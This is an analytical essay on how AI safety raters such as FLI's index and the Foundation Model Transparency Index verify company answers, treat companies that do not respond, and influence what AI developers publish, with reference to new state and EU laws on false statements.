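FLI's reviewers saw the sharpest contrast between whistleblowing policy and practice at Meta, because the company enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. According to a report FLI cites, her lawyer says he can't promote her memoir either.

Meta may not have broken its own policy, though. It scored 10 out of 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits but 0 for stating that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. This gap was visible in the individual scores but not in the average of 4.7. A rater could give more weight to an exception for whistleblowing, because without one a company can use a non-disparagement agreement to silence people whom the rest of the policy seems to protect.

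FLI's reviewers also considered the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba inconsistent with their policies, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but it cited sexual discrimination as the reason. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI fired her for objecting. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google disputes. The Alibaba case is clearer but dates from 2021. An employee publicly accused her manager of sexual assault after, by her account, the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba, whose code of ethics prohibits retaliation, later dismissed her.

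Other gaps are easier to establish because the company had said it would publish the missing information. In its safety framework, Meta promises to publish a document describing the intended behaviour of each of its frontier models. In June 2026 FLI found no detailed specification for Muse Spark, Meta's leading model in that edition of the index. Meta may still publish one, but a rater shouldn't give the company credit until it does.

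xAI promised in 2025 to keep the published instructions for its Grok chatbot up to date, after unauthorised changes had twice caused public embarrassment. When FLI collected its evidence in mid-2026, the latest update dated from December 2025. That would be fine if xAI had not changed the instructions since, but outsiders can't easily tell.

A published document may also be genuine but out of date or incomplete, and someone may have to examine the model itself to discover what is missing. In 2025 a user extracted a long document about Claude's character from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The constitution Anthropic had published at that point dated from May 2023 and contained 58 short principles. Anthropic published a much fuller one in January 2026. It also publishes Claude's system prompts, the instructions the model receives before a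 conversation, but the programmer Simon Willison examined the model and found that the published versions omit the descriptions of its tools.

xAI's legal status is a case in which outsiders could use official records. A benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. FLI reports that xAI was still presenting itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2025, before the news that it had changed its status became public. FLI takes a company's legal structure into account when grading governance, so relying on xAI's own description could have earned it undeserved credit.

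FLI also concludes that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflict with the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. This is partly a matter of judgment, since a company can oppose a particular law and still take safety seriously. The headline of Cumming's announcement of the winter 2025 edition also calls for caution. According to the headline, practices fall short of public commitments, but according to the text, they fall short of emerging global standards because of uneven depth, specificity and implementation. These claims differ because a company can fall short of a global standard without breaking any promise.

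None of these cases involves a proven false answer in FLI's survey, but that is not very reassuring. They came to light mostly through court cases, employees or visible products, which rarely reveal whether a survey answer is true. The closest case to a false answer is Anthropic's first reply to METR about pressure on its model's reasoning, which Anthropic reconsidered after METR asked for details. FLI's description of its methods doesn't mention follow-up questions of this kind.

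### What the law adds

Several laws now penalise false statements by AI developers, and one also requires audits. Whether these laws help a private rater depends on which statements they cover, both by recipient and by subject.

| Measure | Status | False or misleading statements | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Banned on some subjects; fines up to $1 million | No audit |
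| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Banned on similar subjects | No audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Banned on the same subjects as in California; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Annual audit from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Fines for model providers possible since August 2026 | Fines for misleading answers to the European Commission | Commission can evaluate models |
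| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No penalty | Voluntary outside assessment |

### California's ban on false statements

California's law took effect at the start of 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have additional duties.

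The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty section covers only large developers.

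As worded, the ban covers an answer to a private rater, even one given in confidence, because it isn't limited to official filings or published documents. Google DeepMind's statement that it had fully implemented its framework is clearly on a subject the law covers. If a large developer knowingly gave a materially false answer of this kind, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million. A court would still have to accept this reading, and the meaning of "fully" is open to dispute. Raters could make it easier to prove an answer false by asking for a date or a number, such as the date of the company's last emergency drill.

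Many questions from raters fall outside the ban. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A false answer about carbon emissions or the people who label training data would hardly count as a statement about such a risk. It is less clear whether the ban covers answers about whistleblowing. An answer about reports of catastrophic risks might count as a statement about managing those risks, but an answer about harassment complaints probably would not.

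A company can also avoid the risk by skipping a question, since the ban covers statements and doesn't require anyone to answer a rater. An incomplete answer might still be misleading if the omission changes its meaning.

The Attorney General needs a way to find out that an answer is false. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection covers reports of a false survey answer if the answer violates the law. The law does not list telling FLI or a newspaper as a protected disclosure, so the people best placed to correct a rater's mistake take a greater risk if they contact the rater directly.

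The law also gives raters a minimum standard to compare answers against. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to let those employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. A few months later, Meta told FLI that it was still developing its procedure for such reports. If Meta replied that its existing anonymous hotline already satisfies the law, FLI could ask whether the hotline accepts these reports and whether employees get the monthly updates.

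According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, giving the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. The committee recorded that late amendments also added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

### New York and Illinois

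New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it contains a similar ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or compliance with a framework, also with an exception for good faith. The ban might therefore also cover answers to raters, depending on its exact wording. But Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism yet for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Without one, false statements about compliance are less likely to be discovered, so the bans are less likely to deter them.

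Illinois is trying to solve this problem by requiring annual independent audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but audits become mandatory only in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which also reports that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

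The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the enacted *Public Act 104-0538*, sets out how the audit should work. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

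The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses internal controls and states what information the audit covered. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Raters will therefore be able to compare a company's survey answers with the findings of an auditor who has seen its records. Even a rater that accepts only public information could use these reports.

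The audit might also cover survey answers directly. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on safety frameworks, including a ban on false statements that has the same wording as California's. Read literally, this means the auditor should consider whether a company gave a rater a materially false answer about its framework. In practice, an auditor with limited time will probably concentrate on the framework itself. Raters could make the answers easier to check by publishing those about frameworks in a separate list.

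The audit checks only whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework would prevent a disaster. FLI's reviewers criticised several frameworks for vague thresholds and weak decision-making authority, and a company could pass its audit without correcting either. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on payments that depend on results helps, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

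### Answers to European regulators

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If a company intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, far more than any single penalty in California or Illinois.

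The rule is also stricter on incomplete answers, which it expressly covers. But it applies only to answers the Commission has requested. A company that gave FLI a misleading answer would not violate it, even if the Commission had asked the same question and received a truthful reply. The rule could help raters only indirectly, for instance if the Commission published a decision to fine a company.

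### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, they made voluntary commitments to monitor their models with internal controls, set up a team to oversee the controls, have an outside party assess these practices, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings.

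As written, the outside assessment resembles the Illinois audit, but nobody can fine a company for failing to arrange the assessment or for choosing a friendly assessor. The Center for AI Safety considers the accord effectively self-regulation, although the accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

Five of the nine companies in FLI's index signed the accord, so a rater can ask each of them who carried out the assessment, what the assessor saw and whether the board committee has received the report. The signature alone doesn't show any of this. The accord is unenforceable, but a large developer might violate California's law if it gave a materially false answer about how these controls manage catastrophic risk.

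## What raters do when a company does not answer

Non-response includes both unreturned surveys and unanswered questions. In summer 2026, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) index returned no survey, and some of the other five left questions blank. Raters handle non-response in several ways, each of which can mislead readers.

### Silence, skipped questions and "no changes"

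For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, FLI records only that it received no response. Readers can't tell whether a company decided against answering or nobody dealt with the email. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) separates companies that declined from companies that never replied. This is better practice because a missing reply may not be a deliberate refusal.

A skipped question can also mean several things. In FLI's survey, a company skips the rest of the whistleblowing section if it chooses "Prefer not to answer" at the start or says it has no whistleblowing policy. The later questions are blank in both cases, although only the second company has admitted that it has no policy.

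Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the section by choosing "No changes since last year", which helps the rater only if the company has given details before. Even then, old answers become less reliable each year, especially if the company can renew them all by ticking one box. FLI could reprint each answer with its original date and ask the company to confirm it.

Some companies explain why they won't answer. In the 2025 FMTI, Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues report that Google gave more specific reasons. It argued, for example, that details about training data could help attackers poison the data, that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact, and that the total cost of a model is highly confidential.

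Outsiders can dispute a company's reasons for withholding information more easily when those reasons are specific. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million, Writer disclosed that its model cost $7–8 million, and Meta published the carbon emissions from training Llama 4, so companies can disclose such figures if they want to. But Google's models probably cost far more, and competitors might learn more from knowing how much.

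The FMTI gives a point for some refusals if the company explains them. When a contract forbids disclosure, the company generally gets the point for making that obligation clear. This is fair to a company that has to accept a supplier's terms, but it could also reward a company that asked for the secrecy itself.

### Who refused the transparency index

The FMTI team contacted 23 companies in late April 2025. Seven wrote reports. The team scored six of the companies that did not and left the other ten unscored. Wan and colleagues name only nine of the ten. Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not respond, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

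They list three of the reasons companies gave, without naming the companies. One said it does not view itself as an AI developer. Another said that this type of transparency is not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers. A third said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the results. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for this information because they take on some of the model's risks.

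Lack of time is a more believable explanation, since a company had to answer 100 indicators in four to six weeks and then discuss the draft scores. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Writer and AI21 Labs found the time despite being small, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia could surely have spared a few people if they had considered the index important.

Companies also respond differently to different raters. The FMTI team had contacted all seven companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July 2025 edition a few months before that edition came out. The table combines FLI's record of survey responses with the FMTI's list of report writers.

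| Company | Answered FLI's survey for July 2025 | Wrote a report for the 2025 FMTI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No |

Four of the seven companies cooperated with one rater but not the other. Zhipu AI answered FLI's survey but never replied to the FMTI. Anthropic did not answer the survey, and its only reply to the FMTI was a response to its draft scores. It now has the highest grade in FLI's index. A refusal to answer one rater is therefore weak evidence that a company is secretive in general.

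### Scoring the company anyway

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies that do not respond on public evidence. This keeps them in the ranking, but FLI acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

FLI partly fills gaps in its information about Chinese companies by summarizing Chinese law. Its incident-reporting entries for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai consist of the same summary of Chinese regulations, with nothing about what each company does. For xAI and Mistral, the entries on notifying governments read "No information found". A California law that presumably covers xAI also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. FLI describes that law above the entries but doesn't mention it in xAI's.

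FLI includes the Chinese rules so that reviewers don't judge these companies by American and European habits of publishing policies. That is a good reason, but a law shows only what a company has to do. Reviewers may give a company that didn't answer credit for following a rule when nobody has checked whether it does. FLI concludes that the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation. FLI could reduce the problem by putting legal duties in a separate row for every company.

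When a company does not submit a report, the FMTI team writes one and sends it to the company for correction. Correcting a draft is much less work than answering 100 indicators, so a company that was too busy to write a report may still reply. In 2025, only Anthropic and DeepSeek replied. The reports on the other four companies may therefore omit facts that an employee could have added in minutes, yet their scores look as precise as IBM's. A company could also let the team write its report every year and correct only the mistakes that lower its score.

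The team takes weeks to write reports, so it has to choose which companies to cover. Wan and colleagues chose Anthropic and xAI because they are at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. These choices are sensible, but they led to different results for companies that behaved alike. Microsoft, Midjourney, Nvidia and xAI did not write reports, yet Midjourney and xAI got the lowest scores in the index while Microsoft and Nvidia received no score.

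### Leaving the company out

In 2024 the FMTI scored only companies that wrote reports, so five of the 19 it contacted have no score. This avoids guessing about companies the rater has little evidence about. But it also makes the industry look more open than it is, because companies that expect a low score have more reason not to take part.

Leaving out companies that refuse to take part can raise the average score. The 14 companies that took part in 2024 averaged 58, while companies that wrote no report in 2025 averaged 25. If the five companies missing in 2024 had also scored 25, that year's average would have been about 49. This is only a rough illustration because the indicators changed between the two years. Still, a reader who saw the figure of 58 could not tell how much the refusals had raised it.

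Leaving a company out also protects it from bad publicity. A rater can limit this protection by listing the companies that refused alongside those it scored, as long as the list is complete. The FMTI's 2025 list omits one company that refused.

### Failing grades and estimates in other industries

CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies about their environmental impact on behalf of investors and large buyers. It has long given an F to companies that don't respond or that send too little information to score. CDP has explained that this F does not mean the company has failed to look after the environment. It revises its scoring method every year, so a rater who wants to copy the rule should check the latest version.

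This rule is simple and gives companies a strong reason to respond. It also discards information, because a company with a detailed public climate report gets the same grade as one that publishes nothing. Readers can easily misunderstand the letter too, because in FLI's index an F means that reviewers looked at the evidence and found it very poor. If an AI rater adopted CDP's rule, it would do better to print "no response" than a letter that also stands for bad practice.

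CDP can also put more pressure on companies than an AI rater can, because a supplier that ignores its request may annoy an important customer. The AI companies' customers don't back FLI's requests, so an automatic F for not answering might only lead the companies to dismiss its index.

S&P Global, an American financial data company, runs the Corporate Sustainability Assessment, a yearly questionnaire on environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. If a company doesn't take part, S&P's analysts can still assess it from public information. S&P also uses statistical models to estimate some missing information for its ESG scores, and it publishes a separate score without these estimates so readers can see how much a company's result depends on them.

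S&P assesses thousands of companies, so it can base its estimates on many firms in the same industry. FLI grades nine, and they differ a lot in size, country and business model, so it has too few similar companies for a useful estimate. Even a much larger sample would not solve the main problem with companies not answering.

### Why raters can't fill in the average

The simplest estimate for a missing answer is the average of the companies that answered. This works if companies fail to answer for reasons unrelated to their practices, such as an email system losing some questionnaires at random. But AI companies choose whether to answer, and a company with little to report has less reason to. For example, the companies that wrote no FMTI report were also less open elsewhere.

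Using the average would also reward silence. Suppose FLI gave every silent company the average overall score of those that answered, which was 1.83 in summer 2026. Mistral would rise from 0.33 to 1.83 and overtake Meta, which answered and got 1.32. Meta and Z.ai would do better by not answering next time. Without them, the average would rise to 2.32, which is more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind scored, so those two would have a reason to stop answering too. If both did, only Anthropic would still answer, and all nine companies would get its C+.

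Assuming the worst is safer for the rater but also inaccurate. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 40% of all companies had a practice, compared with 17% of those for which a public search found nothing. Giving the companies in that smaller group the overall average would credit them with the practice at more than twice the true rate. Giving them all 0 would miss the roughly one in six that had it. The best estimate lies between 0 and the average, but nobody knows where for AI companies.

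### Should silence cost points?

The main argument for a penalty is that a refusal to answer is evidence about a company's practices. A company that has arranged good outside testing can describe it in a few sentences and improve its reputation, so one that says nothing when asked directly is somewhat more likely to have nothing good to describe. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, made a related argument when he told Axios that taking part in the survey shows that companies care.

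Penalizing companies that don't answer also protects those that answer honestly, because without a penalty, an honest answer can leave a company worse off than no answer. After OpenAI admitted in the survey that it had no written policy of notifying authorities about a model that exceeds its own limits, FLI recommended that it commit to doing so. FLI made no such recommendation to Mistral, which hadn't answered.

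But companies also have reasons for silence that are unrelated to safety. A small developer may have nobody to coordinate answers from the legal, security and research teams. Lawyers may advise leaving questions blank because of California's ban on false statements. Wan and colleagues think companies share less about risks than about capabilities because disclosing risks could make lawsuits more likely.

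Language may also matter, since FLI prints its survey in English and two of the three Chinese companies didn't answer it. The third, Z.ai, did, so any language barrier can be overcome. DeepSeek may have less freedom to answer than the others. FLI cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to engage with the media without approval. A company under such an instruction might well be cautious about any published questionnaire from abroad, even though a safety survey is not a media interview.

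Some companies may distrust the rater. Axios notes that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts, and its chief executive has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". Mistral has not given either view as its reason for ignoring the survey, but a company that holds them is unlikely to expect a fair grade.

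A small penalty seems justified for large companies, which have the resources to answer, but not an automatic failing grade. Before penalizing a company, the rater should send reminders, offer to help with translation and, if the company refuses, ask it for a reason that can be published. "Our team was too busy" would be much less convincing from Alibaba than from a start-up with 50 employees.

### Does FLI count the same silence twice?

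FLI in effect counts a company's failure to submit its survey at least twice. Submission is one of FLI's ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that does not respond fails to meet that indicator. It also leaves reviewers without its survey answers on whistleblowing, outside testing and other subjects. The grading scale for information sharing adds to the effect, because FLI tells reviewers that "limited or inconsistent cooperation" fits a D and "no credible cooperation" an F.

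The survey indicator itself probably has little effect. If a reviewer weights all ten indicators equally and grades a submitted survey as an A+ and a missing one as an F, submitting the survey raises the domain score by 0.43 points. The overall score is the average of six domains, so it rises by about 0.07. That could have changed only one position in the summer 2026 ranking, where Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. But reviewers choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

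The indicator measures willingness to cooperate with FLI in particular, which weakens the defense that it measures willingness to cooperate while the others measure what the company does. Another of the ten indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which FLI elsewhere describes as its own. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company that disagrees with FLI's politics may therefore do badly on both indicators, even if it readily shares information with governments and other researchers.

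The indicator also does not reflect how much of the form a company completed. FLI records both Google DeepMind and OpenAI as having submitted a response, although Google DeepMind skipped almost the entire whistleblowing section and OpenAI completed most of it.

FLI's summary table has a row showing which companies answered the survey. FLI could keep this row, add the share of questions each company answered, and stop counting survey participation toward the grade. Companies would still have a reason to take part, because readers would see which ones had refused and reviewers would have less evidence in those companies' favour.

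## How the evidence rule changes what companies publish

A rating can change what the public knows about AI companies, because companies consider what will earn them credit when they decide what to publish. If a rater scores only public documents, a company has an extra reason to publish its safety policy. That reason disappears if the company can earn the same credit by sharing the policy with the rater in confidence.

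### Why silence can force companies to disclose

In theory, good companies might publish even if no rater asked them to, because silence would make them look worse than they are. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) develop this argument for sellers who can prove how good their products are. Economists call the resulting chain of disclosures unravelling.

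Suppose five companies have safety practices of quality 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each can publish its number for free but can't publish a false one. Readers know the five numbers but not which company has which, so they assume that each company that doesn't publish has the average quality of all those that don't.

| Round | Still silent | Readers' estimate for each | Who publishes | Gain from publishing |
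|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Nobody | 0 |

At first, readers assume every company has quality 6, so the best one publishes and gains 4 points. The average of the others then falls to 5, which gives the company with quality 8 more reason to publish, and so on. In the end only the worst company is silent, and readers know its quality exactly.

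The company with quality 4 would have preferred every company to stay silent, because readers would then have assumed its quality was 6. It publishes anyway, because by round 4 readers would assume its quality was 3 if it stayed silent.

The chain depends on readers being able to trust what companies publish. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith assumes that disclosures are truthful and gives an audit as one thing that could make them so. AI companies mostly publish unaudited self-reports. If a company with quality 4 can claim to be a 10, readers have less reason to believe a company that really is a 10, so that company gains less by publishing.

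### Why the chain stops short

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) adds the assumption that companies lose something by publishing. If the loss is 2.5 points in the example, the companies with quality 10 and 8 still publish, because publishing raises readers' estimates of them by 4 and 3 points. The company with quality 6 would gain only 2 points, so it stays silent along with the two worst, and readers estimate the quality of all three at 4. If the loss is more than 4 points, no company publishes.

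Disclosure can expose AI companies to expensive lawsuits, and it might also help their competitors. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Eight of the thirteen companies in their 2025 index got no points on the five indicators for the properties of training data, such as its size and languages.

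*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers readers who can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten companies, two each of quality 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and only one in each pair has hired an auditor. The other five have no audit to publish. The audited companies with quality 10, 8 and 6 publish their results. The seven silent companies are the five unaudited ones, whose average quality is 6, and the audited ones with quality 4 and 2. Readers can't tell these seven apart, so they estimate each one's quality at the group average, about 5.1. The audited company with quality 4 therefore does better by hiding its audit, even though publishing it would cost nothing.

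A rater can make this kind of hiding harder by asking companies directly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey asks whether a company has a whistleblowing policy and whether outsiders can read it. In FLI's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which prints the answers for the winter edition, Anthropic and xAI both said they had a policy that was not public, so readers knew that these companies had policies they could publish.

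The chain may also stop because companies gain little from a high score. In the five-company example, unravelling starts because the best company has a lot to gain by standing out. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), the five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, scored between 31 and 46 out of 100 and ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but have little incentive to aim for the highest.

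### Publishing or confiding

A rater who accepts confidential evidence gives companies an alternative to publishing it. Let b be the value to a company of full credit for a piece of evidence, and let c be what the company loses by publishing it, including through any help it gives competitors. The company loses less, k, by sharing it with the rater in confidence. The rater gives confidential evidence a share d of full credit, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

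The company gets b − c if it publishes, db − k if it confides in the rater, and 0 if it does neither. It publishes only if two conditions hold:

- b ≥ c, because otherwise it would do better to stay silent.
- (1 − d)b ≥ c − k, because otherwise it would do better to confide. The left side is the credit it would lose by confiding, and the right side is the cost it would save.

If b is 10, c is 6 and k is 1, publishing is worth 4 to the company, whatever credit the rater gives for confidential evidence.

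| Share of credit for confidential evidence (d) | Value of confiding | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Publishes |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | Publishes |
| 0.5 | 4 | Either |
| 0.75 | 6.5 | Confides |
| 1 | 9 | Confides |

The company publishes the evidence when d is below 0.5 and keeps it private when d is above 0.5. A rater who gives full credit for confidential evidence learns no more about this company than one who counts only public evidence, and the public learns less.

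The more it costs a company to publish, the lower the d at which it switches from publishing to confiding. A company with a publishing cost of 9 switches once d is above 0.2, while one with a cost of 3 continues to publish until d reaches 0.8. If publishing costs 12, the company will never publish, because full credit is worth only 10. In that case, giving credit for confidential evidence doesn't reduce what the public sees, and if d is above 0.1, the rater learns something the company would otherwise have kept to itself.

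These numbers are invented, and the model counts only rewards from the rater. Customers and employees may also reward a company for publishing, but they can't reward it for a briefing they never hear about. If 3 of the 10 points came from them, confiding would be worth 7d − 1, and the company would keep publishing until d reached about 0.71.

Nobody has tested the model on AI companies, since no public scorecard of them is known to give credit for confidential evidence. It still gives raters a reason to consider how their rules affect what companies publish, because accepting confidential documents may make grades more accurate but leave the public with less information.

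### What published answers can replace

A survey with published answers avoids this problem because a company gets credit from FLI only for answers it lets FLI publish. But if publishing an answer would hurt the company more than the credit would help it, the company will leave the question blank, and FLI will learn no more than the public does.

Cumming, announcing the winter 2025 edition for FLI, wrote that the survey had given the public critical new information. That description seems fair for what the survey revealed about Google DeepMind's unpublished whistleblowing policy. The company said the policy prohibits all seven forms of retaliation on FLI's list, from dismissal to blacklisting, and that employees may turn to regulators if the company misses its deadlines for investigating a report.

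However, a company can publish an answer about its policy instead of the policy itself. FLI scored Google's unpublished policy slightly above OpenAI's published one, so Google had little to gain on this indicator by publishing its own, and it had still not done so in summer 2026. FLI also has an indicator for how much of the policy is public, which gives Google some reason to publish more.

Google DeepMind avoided having to explain why its whistleblowing policy was private. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a reason only if a company chose the option "Non-public policy exists". Google DeepMind instead chose the option for a public policy and linked to its code of conduct, adding that it had several internal policies on whistleblowing. FLI's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) still lists the company as having no public-facing policy and notes that it has given no reason.

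### Model-weight security

Disclosures about how companies protect model weights are the clearest sign that a rating can bring out new information. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject. In the 2025 FMTI, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures, and the index prompted some of these disclosures.

The index probably prompted fewer new disclosures than these figures suggest. Wan and colleagues don't list the eight companies, but their published scores for risk mitigation imply that the eight were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had apparently published something on the subject by the end of 2024. Mistral neither wrote a report nor replied to its draft score, so the FMTI team must have found its measures in public documents. AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer are therefore the companies most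 likely to have disclosed their measures for the first time because of the index.

Even four new disclosures would be a good result on a subject companies had said so little about. One reason for them may be that the index asks for a description too general to help a thief much. Wan and colleagues believe that a company can earn the point with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google seem to agree, since both earned the point even though they withhold other information to protect their technology. A rater can therefore make publishing less risky by asking for less detail, but readers then learn less about how well the measures work.

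### Disclosures that did not last

The FMTI has been less successful at getting companies to keep disclosing. Seven companies wrote reports in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. The FMTI team had asked at least four of the seven that dropped out to take part again: Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. The team contacted only developers that had released a model in 2025, so it may not have asked some of the others.

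A fall like this could reinforce itself, just as unravelling does in the opposite direction. In the five-company example, readers would rate a silent company 3 if only the two worst were silent, but 5 if all except the best were. When well-regarded companies stop writing reports, readers have less reason to think badly of the next company that stops. This may have happened in 2025, although no company that gave the FMTI team its reasons mentioned what other companies were doing.

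AI21 Labs continued to write reports but disclosed less in them. In 2024 it reported that training its Jurassic-2 model had taken 6 × 10^23 computing operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions at 2 to 300 tonnes. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its newer model, Jamba 1.6, and wrote that its computing suppliers had their own sustainability programmes. It also described its hardware less precisely. In 2024 it had listed 768 Nvidia processors and 2,048 of Google's, while in 2025 it mentioned about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

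AI21 Labs left its old figures public but didn't publish new ones. A company chooses again what to publish with every model it releases. For example, OpenAI explained in its system card for GPT-4 how it warns, suspends and bans users who break its rules, but its card for o3 contains much less on the subject. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4. Wan and colleagues link such declines in disclosure to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. If they are right, companies have more to lose by publishing the same facts than they did a few years ago, and a rating would have to offer more credit to keep disclosure at the same level.

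### Did FLI's survey lead companies to publish their whistleblowing policies?

FLI asks more questions about whistleblowing than about any other subject, so its survey is most likely to have had an effect there. Of the companies it grades, OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* connects the policy with a public row that July over non-disclosure agreements. Insiders said the agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. The row explains OpenAI's timing much better than FLI's first edition, which also dates from 2024.

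Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked about it. FLI's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, published in July, praised OpenAI as the only company with a published policy. That same month, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to report risks at AI companies, began a campaign for companies to publish their policies. Its appeal, *Call on AI companies*, cited FLI's findings. Anthropic then answered FLI's survey for the winter edition and said that it expected to share more "in the near future". FLI released that edition on 2 December, and AIWI reported the publication of Anthropic's policy on 18 December.

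The survey therefore came first, but nothing shows that it caused the decision. FLI had asked companies with a private policy to explain why it was private. Anthropic only referred FLI to its *Voluntary Commitments* web page and gave no reason for keeping the policy private or for planning to publish more. Neither Transformer nor AIWI reports a reason from the company. Anthropic was already planning to publish more when it answered the survey, so its winter grades can't have prompted the decision. The summer edition, AIWI's campaign and the survey question itself could all have contributed.

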